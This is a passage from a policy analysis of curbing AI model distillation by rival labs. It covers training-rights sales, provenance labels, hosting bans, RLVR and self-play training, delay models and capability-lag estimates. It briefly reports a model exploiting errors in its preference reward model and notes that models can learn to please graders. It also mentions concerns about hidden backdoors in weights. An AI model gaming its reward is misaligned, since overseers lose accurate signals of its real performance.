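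Sequoia proposes that frontier laboratories sell verified Western companies the right to train directly on their models, perhaps with a delay, with audits and without the most dangerous biological and cyber skills. This would make lawful developers less dependent on Chinese models and benefit the kind of start-ups that Sequoia funds. But Sequoia would also let the buyers publish the resulting models. Chinese laboratories could then lawfully download these models and train on them, so the plan would weaken a restriction meant to preserve a national lead unless the rights excluded open release.

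Provenance labels, which state where a model's training data came from, would help buyers and investigators only if they named the teacher models. Thinking Machines' *Training Data Documentation* says that the company "generates and uses synthetic data" but doesn't name Kimi K2.5, the Moonshot model named in the company's announcement. The software developer Simon Willison found "almost nothing of interest" in the document. A better label would give the teacher's name and version, how the developer obtained its outputs, and which training stage used them. Gomes lists provenance registries among the possible responses to distillation. A registry would have gaps even if developers reported honestly, since Thinking Machines can report that it used K2.5 but can't know everything that Moonshot used to train it.

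Purchasing rules have the same gap. IAPS's proposed ban on federal use of models made by an "entity of concern" would cover Kimi but not Inkling, because an American company made Inkling. Extending the ban to every model with a Chinese teacher or base would affect much of the American industry. Sequoia cites figures showing that Qwen's share of new fine-tunes and adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. A narrow rule would do little to slow the spread of capabilities, but it may still make sense for defence systems, where Sequoia worries that a model could contain a backdoor that isn't visible in its weights.

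### Limits on hosting and release

Congress could forbid American cloud platforms and model-sharing websites from offering models built through unauthorised distillation. This would inconvenience users who can't run a large model themselves. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and even at 4 bits each, holding them in memory would take at least 18 Nvidia H100 chips. But foreign websites could still host the weights, and a laboratory that trains large models has enough chips to run K3. Smaller models are even harder to control because people can run them on their own devices. Stanford FSI's *China's AI Heist* reports that capable open-weight models are moving onto laptops and phones.

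A hosting ban would also fall heavily on American customers. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that companies were already moving to cheaper Chinese models before K3 appeared. White argues in *Eight Days in China* that restricting the distillation behind such models would hurt American researchers and developers at least as much as Chinese laboratories. This argument probably overstates the harm from a rule against false accounts, since existing open models would remain available. It is a fair objection to banning the models, however.

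Washington has even less control over whether a Chinese laboratory publishes its weights. It can restrict American releases, which have also spread capabilities abroad. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that many Chinese laboratories initially built on Meta's Llama. Beijing could close the route to everyone outside China. Sequoia cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities had discussed restricting overseas access to advanced models but had not announced a final policy.

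Chinese laboratories currently have several reasons to keep publishing open-weight models. In *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026) say these include international influence and a wish to undermine American laboratories' revenue. They also think distillation makes the models cheaper to train, so making distillation harder could weaken the case for giving them away. A Fudan University analysis describes the American campaign against distillation as a sign of deeper unease about China's open-source models.

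### Whom withholding delays

Gomes defends open weights partly by arguing that most countries can't train or host frontier models. According to research he cites, only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs. He argues that if the main alternative is an unmonitored service or an illicit supplier, restricting open models moves the risk somewhere harder to see.

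The case for withholding weights is strongest for skills that help attackers. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) assigns each group a rate $\lambda$ at which it finds an adequate substitute for a withheld model. Distillation, theft and rival releases each add to that rate. After $t$ years, the probability that a group still has no substitute is $e^{-\lambda t}$, and an open release would increase its chance of having the capability by that amount.

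Commey's assumed baseline rates are $\lambda = 0.95$ for sophisticated adversaries and $\lambda = 0.70$ for ordinary defenders. At these rates, 61% of the adversaries but only 50% of the defenders would have a substitute after one year of withholding. An open release would therefore raise the defenders' access by 50 percentage points and the adversaries' by 39. But it would raise the access of opportunistic criminals with no other route by almost 100 points. Commey doesn't conclude that release is generally better, because that depends on how much harm each group would do and on release being irreversible.

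A compromise is to give selected defenders the model first and publish the weights later. The head start succeeds only if the defenders deploy protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If deployment happens at rate $\mu$ and the private period lasts $\tau$ years, Commey's assumptions give a probability of success of

$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda_S}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda_S)\tau}\right)$$

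where $\lambda_S$ is the adversaries' rate. If defenders take six months on average ($\mu = 2$) and $\lambda_S$ is 0.95, a six-month private period succeeds 52% of the time and a one-year period 64%. However long the period, the probability can't exceed 68%, because adversaries have other routes. Making distillation harder lowers $\lambda_S$ and so raises that ceiling.

### Why the first release sets the timing

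The second-hand route opens only when someone releases a model good enough to teach the skill. Let $R_j$ be the date on which intermediary $j$ releases such a model, $s$ the time Laboratory B needs to learn from it, and $T_{\text{own}}$ the date by which B would gain the skill some other way. B then has the skill at

$$T_B = \min\left(T_{\text{own}},\ \min_j R_j + s\right)$$

Suppose one intermediary will release its model in month 6 and another in month 8. B needs two months to learn from either model and would otherwise get the skill in month 14. B then gets the skill in month 8, using the first model. If a provider's defences delay only the first intermediary by five months, B uses the second model and gets the skill in month 10, two months late. If the defences delay both intermediaries by five months, B gets the skill in month 13, five months late.

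Delaying the first laboratory to distil a frontier model also delays everyone who builds on its open weights, but only until another capable open-weight model appears. A provider gains more by protecting a new model against every laboratory likely to distil it and release the weights than by pursuing just one of them. Early protection matters most because later measures can't withdraw weights that are already public. Some anecdotal evidence suggests that laboratories wait for one another. One person told AI Proem that months of experiments at their organisation could produce less than waiting for DeepSeek's next release.

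The first release can be a dataset instead of a model. For a narrow skill, a published dataset as small as the one from s1 could open the route months before any intermediary had a model ready.

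## Judging what a rival can rebuild without a teacher

A laboratory that lost access to frontier models and found no adequate open-weight replacement would have to rely on teacher-free training, which develops a capability using self-generated data and automatic checks, without a stronger model's outputs. The main method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model learns from its own attempts at problems.

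### How RLVR works

DeepSeek's researchers describe one RLVR algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each problem, it goes through four steps:

1. The model writes a group of separate attempts.
2. A program checks each attempt and gives it a reward, such as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the rest of the group.
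4. It adjusts the model's weights to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The comparison gives each attempt a number, its advantage. If the group has $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary.

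If a model makes eight attempts at an equation and gets two right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of $(1-0.25)/0.433 \approx 1.73$, and each wrong attempt has an advantage of $(0-0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. If six of the eight attempts were right, a correct one would have an advantage of only 0.58, so the algorithm reinforces rare successes most strongly.

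The update then changes the weights to increase

$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability that the updated model would write attempt $i$, divided by the probability under the model that wrote it. The clip function keeps this ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, which removes the incentive to change the model too much because of one group. $D$ measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized.

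When all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so no attempt has an advantage. The model learns nothing about how to solve the problem, even though the laboratory has paid for the attempts. The same happens when all eight succeed.

### What a teacher adds

A model can therefore improve at a problem only if it sometimes succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. The table uses illustrative success rates to compare a model that almost never solves a problem with the same model after it has imitated a teacher's solutions to similar problems.

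| | Before imitation | After imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate per attempt | 0.1% | 5% |
| Chance that 16 attempts include a success | 1.6% | 56% |
| Attempts needed for a 56% chance | About 820 | 16 |
| Average number of attempts per success | 1,000 | 20 |

In this example, the teacher saves the laboratory about 98% of the attempts. A laboratory without a teacher can pay for the extra attempts, or it can start with easier problems and raise the difficulty as the model improves.

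Extra attempts get expensive when tasks are long. At the $2.20 per million tokens that DeepSeek charged for R1, 1,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each would cost about $22. If each attempt took 10 million tokens, as a large software project might, one success would cost about $22,000 if one attempt in 1,000 succeeded, and $440 if one in 20 did. A teacher probably saves the most money on long tasks that a model rarely completes.

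### What DeepSeek achieved without a teacher's examples

The best-known test of RLVR alone is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained before R1. DeepSeek started with the base model of V3, skipped supervised fine-tuning, and rewarded only correct answers and the required format. Each training step covered 32 problems with 16 attempts at each. After 10,400 steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%.

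The model's responses also became much longer, and it checked its work and tried other approaches more often. Words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common.

R1-Zero was nevertheless a poor product because its output mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. To make R1, DeepSeek added supervised fine-tuning and further reinforcement learning. The table compares the two models.

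| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 12.2% | 53.3% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 24.7% | 87.6% |

RLVR alone was enough for competition mathematics and science questions, but not for editing code or following instructions. According to DeepSeek, its own R1-Zero model wrote the solutions for the additional reasoning examples, a program discarded the wrong ones, and its V3 model and its human annotators made the rest easier to read. This is only the company's account, but it describes a way to produce the examples without an outside teacher.

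DeepSeek puts the cost of R1-Zero's training at $202,000, based on 512 Nvidia H800 chips running for about 198 hours at $2 per chip per hour. The total for R1, including R1-Zero, was $294,000. Neither figure includes the base model, staff or earlier experiments.

The published settings also imply that earlier estimates of R1's reinforcement learning were too high. Under those settings, R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts, roughly a hundredth of the 520 million that follow from Epoch AI's assumptions about R1. Even if every attempt had reached the length limit, R1-Zero would have generated only about 210 billion tokens, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 2 trillion for R1. The cost of this training was therefore not much of an obstacle for a laboratory that already had a strong base model.

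### Reinforcement learning against distillation

DeepSeek also compared the two methods on the same base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. It trained one copy with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science. It fine-tuned another on 800,000 examples from R1, with no reinforcement learning afterwards.

| Test | Reinforcement learning only | Distillation from R1 | Difference in points |
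|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% | 25.6 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% | 2.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% | 7.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% | 17.0 |

The distilled model scored higher on every test, by a wide margin on the AIME and LiveCodeBench. DeepSeek concluded that smaller models trained by reinforcement learning need enormous computing power and may still perform worse than distilled ones. But the comparison leaves out the cost of making the teacher, which a laboratory without one would have to pay.

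A larger base model can make up for the missing teacher. R1-Zero, which was built on the much larger V3, scored higher on the AIME than the distilled 32-billion-parameter model. In early experiments, DeepSeek saw no meaningful improvement on the AIME in models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, but did in models with 32, 230 and 671 billion. A rival that can pre-train a large model is much better placed to do without a teacher than a start-up working with a small one.

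### Models that write their own problems

R1-Zero trained without a teacher's solutions, but it still needed tens of thousands of problems with known answers. Zhao, Wu and colleagues removed this requirement in *Absolute Zero* (2025). One model invents programming puzzles and solves them, while a Python interpreter checks both the puzzles and the answers.

Each puzzle has a program, an input and an output. The model might write a program that removes duplicates from a list and reverses it, with the input [3, 1, 3]. Python runs the program to find the correct output. The solver has to work out one missing part: the output from the program and input, an input that would produce the output, or a program that fits several examples.

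The model also earns a reward for inventing useful puzzles. If the solver's average success rate on a puzzle is $\bar{r}$, the reward for proposing it is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1 \\ 1-\bar{r} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A puzzle that the model solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875, and one that it solves seven times earns 0.125. Puzzles it always or never solves earn nothing, because the solver would learn nothing from them.

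This training started from a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 specialised in code. It raised the model's average score on coding tests from 56.6% to 61.6%, and on mathematics tests from 23.9% to 39.1%, although the model had practised only on code. The trained model's overall score was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 human-selected problems.

The gain grew with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 gained only 3.2 points, so the method depends heavily on the base model.

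The results were still far below those of distillation. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 20.0% on the 2024 AIME, while DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size scored 55.5%. The two models started from different versions of Qwen2.5 and were scored differently, but that probably doesn't explain a 35-point gap.

R-Zero, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses one model to write mathematics questions and another to answer them. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) explains that the question writer gets more reward for questions the solver is uncertain about and less for repetitive ones. Unlike a Python program, an invented mathematics question has no answer that a computer can look up, so these systems often treat the solver's most common answer as correct. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, this method will usually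 reinforce the mistake.

Later systems have tried to improve the checks or extend this kind of training, called self-play, to other work. Agent0 lets the solver use tools. SPICE writes questions and reference answers from documents, which supply facts the model may not know, and R-Few uses some human-labelled examples as a guide. *SPADE* (2026) moves self-play into synthetic environments that a computer can run. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) divides the reward for long tasks into parts that a program can check, which could help with the long projects where a single success takes so many resources.

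*SCOPE* (2026) applies self-play to open-ended tasks such as research and writing without human-selected data, and reports gains that carry over to other tasks. This may be the most important extension, because open-ended work usually depends on human-written prompts, reference answers or a frontier model as the judge. None of these systems has yet been tested at the scale of a frontier model with a comparison like the one DeepSeek ran at 32 billion parameters.

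### Looking for hidden teachers

Researchers often describe these methods as using "zero data", but the phrase refers only to the training the methods add. The base model has already learned from an enormous amount of text, some of which other AI models may have written. The table shows what outside help remains in each case.

| System | Source of the tasks | Check on the answers | Outside help that remains |
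|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Existing problems | Answer keys and test programs | Human-written problems, and a base model that had seen OpenAI models' answers on the web |
| Absolute Zero | The model itself | Running the program | The base model's training data |
| R-Zero | A second model | Agreement among the solver's answers | The base model's training data |
| Agent0 | A second model | Agreement, with help from tools | The base model's training data and the tools |
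| SPICE | Documents | Reference answers taken from them | The documents and the base model's training data |

DeepSeek's researchers say that, besides the OpenAI answers, V3's training data contained many examples of reasoning in its mathematics and code. But the data ended in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1, so it couldn't have included o1's answers.

As a further check, DeepSeek repeated the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024. After about 10,000 training updates, the resulting model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, against 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. On the 2025 AIME, which didn't exist when Alibaba trained the base model, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%. The base model came out before o1, so it couldn't have been trained on o1's answers, but it could have been trained on answers from earlier chatbots, which had been spreading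 online since 2022.

Newer base models are harder to use for such tests because R1 and its successors have made long reasoning traces widely available. A cleaner experiment would use a base model trained only on text from before ChatGPT's release.

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik and Dolev (2026) avoid the problem by training without natural text. One model searches for computer-generated sequences that are just hard enough for a second model to learn from, and the second learns to predict them. The resulting models could pick up patterns from a prompt, and they discovered recognisable mathematical sequences. The researchers call this an initial proof of concept. Such training has no hidden teacher, but it also can't teach a model facts about the world, such as the capital of Australia.

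R1-Zero is good evidence of what a laboratory could do after losing access to a rival's models, even if V3 learned from OpenAI's answers, because a new ban wouldn't remove that knowledge from V3 or from text already on the web. But if V3 did learn from those answers, R1-Zero doesn't prove that a laboratory could have reached the same level without ever benefiting from another model.

### Whether RLVR adds new abilities

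The strongest challenge to teacher-free training comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), some of whom also worked on Absolute Zero. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, they tested whether RLVR lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. They used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

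A hypothetical example shows why the number of attempts matters. Before RLVR, a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Afterwards, it solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other, so its average score with one attempt rises from 5% to 45%. But with 100 attempts per problem, the original model has a 99.4% chance of solving each, while the trained model still solves only one.

Yue and colleagues found that models trained with RLVR did better with one attempt at problems in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, but the original models usually caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine points higher than its RLVR-trained version when each had 128 attempts.

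Lucky guesses explain little of this. The researchers read the original model's solutions to 25 grade-school problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. Unlike RLVR, distillation let student models learn new ways of reasoning from the teacher and solve problems they could not solve before.

This fits what Javaheri and colleagues found when they added reinforcement learning after distillation. On this view, a lab without a teacher can make full use of its base model but can't easily go beyond that model's abilities.

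*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that reinforcement learning can extend a model's reasoning if the tasks follow a suitable curriculum. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods, and suggest that longer training, better exploration and tasks with many steps could change the result. They tested models of at most 32 billion parameters, and a frontier laboratory can train a much larger model for longer.

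Even if RLVR only makes a model more reliable, the commercial effect can be large. A customer who asks for one answer gets little benefit from a model that would have found the solution on its hundredth attempt. The laboratory can also add the solutions the model now finds reliably to the next base model's training data, which might let that model solve harder problems. Nobody has shown how many times this cycle can repeat before the gains stop.

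### Running out of useful problems

Progress also depends on a steady supply of problems at the right difficulty. Once a model solves a problem 99% of the time, all the attempts in a group of 16 will succeed about 85% of the time, and the model learns nothing from those groups. A model that writes its own problems can replace the ones that have become too easy, but it may keep producing variations of one puzzle or make puzzles harder in useless ways, such as by adding long calculations.

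Penalties for repetition help with the first of these problems. Absolute Zero instead shows the model some of its earlier puzzles and prompts it to write different ones. Even so, after about 200 training steps its smallest model stopped improving on the kinds of puzzle it had practised, while the two larger models kept improving.

Computing power limits how many ideas a laboratory can try. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more of it for experiments than for final training runs. The $202,000 for R1-Zero covers one successful run, and a laboratory without a teacher may go through many failed runs before it finds tasks and settings that work.

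### Skills with and without cheap checks

*Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) notes that most self-play research focuses on code and mathematics because programs can check the answers there. Other skills are much harder to check. The last column of the table is inferred from how RLVR works, not measured.

| Skill | Possible check | Main weakness of the check | Prospects without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
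| Coding | Run the program and its tests | Tests can miss bad design, and large projects take hours | Good, but slower for large projects |
| Mathematics | Compare the final answer or verify a formal proof | A program can't easily judge an ordinary written proof | Good |
| Cyber operations | See whether an attack works in a simulated network | Real networks have defenders and unfamiliar systems | Good for contained exercises, uncertain for real operations |
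| Laboratory biology | Mark exam answers or run the experiment | Experiments are slow and use up materials | Fair for theory, poor for practical work |
| Judgement | Ask people or another model | Experts disagree, and a model can learn to please the grader | Poor |

Within each field, some answers are easier to check than others. DeepSeek's training included about 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, nearly a third of them on biology, and a program could mark them instantly. But if each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts had required a laboratory experiment costing $100, the checks alone would have cost $530 million. In mathematics, DeepSeek left out proofs because it couldn't reliably mark them.

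Slow evaluation also held back R1's software engineering, because DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on tasks that took so long to check. R1 scored 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, only seven points more than V3. It beat V3 by almost 30 points on LiveCodeBench, whose short programs a computer can test quickly. A laboratory could reduce this engineering limit by running many tests in parallel.

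When no program can judge an answer, a laboratory can train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. DeepSeek did this for helpfulness and found that the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell, because the model being trained had learned to exploit errors in the second model. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning.

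CNAS argues that a highly capable teacher is valuable for grading complex work. Lambert doubts that Chinese laboratories use the strongest American models this way, because such grading is unreliable and would cost too much across millions of attempts. Both could be right, since using a teacher might be worth the cost for grading a few thousand difficult reports but not for grading every attempt in a long training run.

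Researchers can sometimes create a way to check a model's answers. *Hallucination Self-Play* has one model write false statements and another write faithful ones, so a third can practise telling them apart. This works because the researchers know which model wrote each statement. The method is harder to apply to a question such as whether a company should enter a new market, because nobody knows the right answer in advance.

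### What could replace the teacher

A laboratory without a frontier model to distill from can still pay experts, learn from its users, build training environments or use its own earlier models. The table compares these substitutes.

| Substitute | Where it helps most | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Paid experts | First examples in a new field, and judgement | High cost per example |
| Product usage data | Everyday requests and preferences | Needs many users and their permission, and users may prefer wrong answers |
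| Training environments | Coding, cyber skills and other work with testable results | Slow and difficult to build |
| The laboratory's own models | Cleaning data, writing tests and grading simple answers | May repeat their own mistakes |

A laboratory can afford to pay experts to write examples if it needs only a starting point. In the s1 experiment, 1,000 examples were enough. If each took an expert two hours at $100 an hour, they would cost $200,000. At the same rate, the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 would cost $160 million. By DeepSeek's figures, those examples came to about 4.3 billion tokens, which would have cost about $260,000 at o1's list price. A laboratory that lost its teacher would therefore have to choose examples much more carefully.

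China's shortage of good data vendors would at first make it harder for a laboratory there to use human experts in place of a teacher model. But the experts wouldn't have to write every answer. In a new field where a program can check the work, they could provide the first few hundred solutions, after which the model could generate more and the program could discard the failures. For tasks that require judgement, the laboratory would need experts throughout training, and the cost would keep rising.

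Usage data costs less to collect, but it mostly reflects what customers already ask for. DeepSeek took the questions for its helpfulness grader from public datasets and from users who had agreed to share them, then had V3 compare the answers. A coding product can provide better evidence, because a user who runs a program, rejects a change or fixes a bug shows whether the model's work was useful. Laboratories with popular products therefore have an advantage, though a smaller one in research-level physics, where they may have few expert users.

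DeepSeek's work on programming problems shows what building an environment involves. The company collected 7,655 problems from two competition websites. The official tests weren't public, so an earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs that generated new ones. The researchers then removed tests that rejected known correct solutions and kept those that exposed known wrong ones. The model that wrote the test generators didn't have to be better at programming than the model in training, because the researchers could check its tests against existing human solutions.

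Laboratories need these environments to train their own models, even if a teacher can answer prompts cheaply. Lambert says that finding good prompts is often the hardest part of preparing fine-tuning data, especially when each prompt needs an environment for later reinforcement learning. A rival that has already built many environments would therefore lose less from a ban than one that has mainly collected answers.

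## Calculating how much delay the restriction buys

A laboratory that loses access to its teacher model can evade the ban, learn from an open-weight model or train without a teacher. One objection is that these alternatives would make a ban on distillation unenforceable.

### The unenforceability argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. A rival can generate unlimited training data with its own models.
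2. This data is as good as a teacher's.
3. Inspectors can't tell the two kinds of data apart.
4. A ban on distillation therefore can't work.

The supply isn't unlimited, because chips cost money and a laboratory can run out of problems of the right difficulty.

Self-generated data compares better with a teacher's for some skills than for others. R1-Zero came close to R1 in competition mathematics without a teacher's examples, but self-generated data is much weaker for work that no program can check. On long tasks, practice may be better than a teacher's examples. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that imitation degrades badly over long tasks. A student that copies successful runs sees few mistakes, so it learns little about recovering from its own. If each step carries a 1% chance of a fatal error, the student will finish a 100-step task only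 37% of the time and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time.

The claim about inspectors is strongest when they examine only a finished model. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (Sen, Wu and Ziani, 2026) cites research in which developers neutralised a watermark both before and after distillation. But a provider can also inspect the accounts on its service, and a laboratory that trains its model on its own problems doesn't need thousands of accounts in false names.

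A restriction is easier to enforce when inspectors have something physical to watch. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that nuclear nonproliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. A frontier provider's API is a much weaker bottleneck, since anyone can copy an answer once the API has returned it. Advanced chips are more like uranium because they are physical goods.

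The conclusion also does not distinguish between two ways a ban can fail. Inspectors may be unable to find violations, or compliance may make little difference because the rival has a good substitute.

| | Compliance would slow rivals a lot | Compliance would barely slow rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors can find breaches | The ban buys time | Rivals obey the ban, but it achieves little |
| Inspectors can't find breaches | Better detection would buy time | Better detection would achieve little |

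Sen and colleagues' economic model covers the left-hand column. In their model, if the chance of detection rises with the amount of distillation, some finite penalty deters distillation completely. If detection is unreliable, they suggest that the provider distill its own model into a cheaper one and sell that to take the competitor's customers. A larger penalty wouldn't help in the right-hand column, because the problem there isn't enforcement.

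### A simple model of delay

The delay is the difference between how long the rival takes under the restriction and how long it would take with free access to the teacher. A rival will use the fastest route that remains, so

$$D = \min(T_{\text{evade}},\ T_{\text{open}},\ T_{\text{own}}) - T_{\text{free}}$$

Each $T$ is the number of months from the frontier model's release until the rival matches a particular capability. The rival can do this by evading the restriction ($T_{\text{evade}}$), learning second-hand from an open-weight model ($T_{\text{open}}$) or training without a teacher ($T_{\text{own}}$). $T_{\text{free}}$ is the time it would need with unrestricted access.

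Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival needs 4 months to reproduce a capability with free access to the model, 5 by evading the provider's account checks, 7 by the second-hand route and 9 without a teacher model. The restriction delays the rival by 1 month, because evasion is the fastest route left. If the provider then improves its checks so much that evasion takes 12 months, the delay grows to only 3 months, because the rival switches to the second-hand route. Making evasion take longer than 7 months therefore adds no delay unless something also slows the second-hand route.

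The same checks might also slow the second-hand route. Suppose that route takes 7 months, with 5 for another laboratory to evade the restriction and 2 for the rival to learn from that laboratory's open model. If evasion instead takes every laboratory 12 months, the second-hand route takes 14. Teacher-free training, at 9 months, is then the fastest option, and the delay is 5 months. The delay is still 3 months if a suitable open-weight model appears anyway, for example because an American company releases one.

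The table varies the example. All the times are invented and in months.

| Case | Free access | Evasion | Second-hand | Teacher-free | Delay | Delay if evasion takes 12 | Delay if evasion takes 12 and no open-weight teacher exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easily checked skill, well-funded rival | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Skill that is hard to check | 4 | 5 | 10 | 24 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
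| Rival short of computing power | 5 | 6 | 9 | 18 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

A skill that is hard to check takes longer to learn without a frontier model as the judge. A rival with little computing power is slower on the second-hand and teacher-free routes because it must generate the data on its own chips. As long as evasion remains easy, though, the delay is only one month in all three cases.

The formula treats each time as known. When the times are uncertain, closing a route that is expected to be slower can also help, because it might have turned out to be the fastest. In Commey's model, for example, the rates of the routes add up. If distillation contributes 0.35 a year to the baseline rate of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, removing it raises the expected wait from $1/0.95 \approx 1.05$ years to $1/0.60 \approx 1.67$, a delay of about seven months. The 0.35 is invented, and adding the rates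 assumes that the routes are independent, which isn't fully true because the second-hand route often depends on someone else's successful distillation.

### How far behind rivals are

No real estimates of $T_{\text{free}}$ or the other times exist, so policy debates usually rely on the capability lag. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and compares the dates on which American and Chinese models reached the same level on it. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

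The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. Its method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. If model $i$ has ability $\theta_i$ and task $j$ has difficulty $\delta_j$, the probability that the model solves the task is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

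CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties from the test results, then looks for the American model closest in ability. On its published scale, where a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten, V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this open-weight model, released in June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2, released the previous December. Its cyber skills matched those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a similar comparison.

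| Evaluator | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese against American models, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight against closed models, January–May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber skills |
| UK AISI | Open-weight against closed models in narrow cyber skills, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |

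The choice of tests can change the measured lag by more than most restrictions could. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 was about two months behind. CAISI included private tests, such as one that has a model rewrite a software tool in another programming language. V4 scored 44% on that test and GPT-5.5 scored 78%, although they were only six points apart on the public GPQA Diamond test.

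Estimates for Kimi K3 differ just as much. Ryan Fedasiuk wrote that China had caught up and that the conventional lag of six to eight months no longer held, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger TheZvi estimated that the model was at least four months behind, with a median guess of six, and suspected that its benchmark scores overstated its practical performance.

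Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely". The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives the difference as 2.7%. The best Chinese models could still be several months behind, because this figure measures the difference in scores rather than the time needed to close it.

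### Why the lag doesn't reveal distillation's share

A rival that is six months behind might have been ten months behind without distillation, or it might have been six months behind anyway. Epoch AI lists three ways for a lab with less computing power to keep up: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' ideas and training on their models' outputs. A distillation ban affects only the third, but the lag reflects all three, along with access to chips.

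The lag also depends on how fast the frontier advances. In the 2026 comparison, Epoch AI found that open-weight models were eight index points, or four months, behind. If the frontier advanced half as fast, the same eight-point gap would equal a lag of eight months.

Individual estimates have wide margins too. Epoch AI scored Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, at 145.1, with a range of 142.8 to 147.0. OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 in April, so the lag was about seven months. But if K2 Thinking's true score was at the top of its range, o3 fell just short of it, and the lag could have been as short as four months, counting from xAI's release of Grok 4. These margins are too wide to detect a one-month delay.

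A model of how a follower catches up can help separate the causes. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, writes the follower's rate of progress as

$$\dot{F}_B = a\,e^{\gamma t}\,\frac{\phi(F_B)}{\phi(0)} + \delta\,(F-F_B)$$

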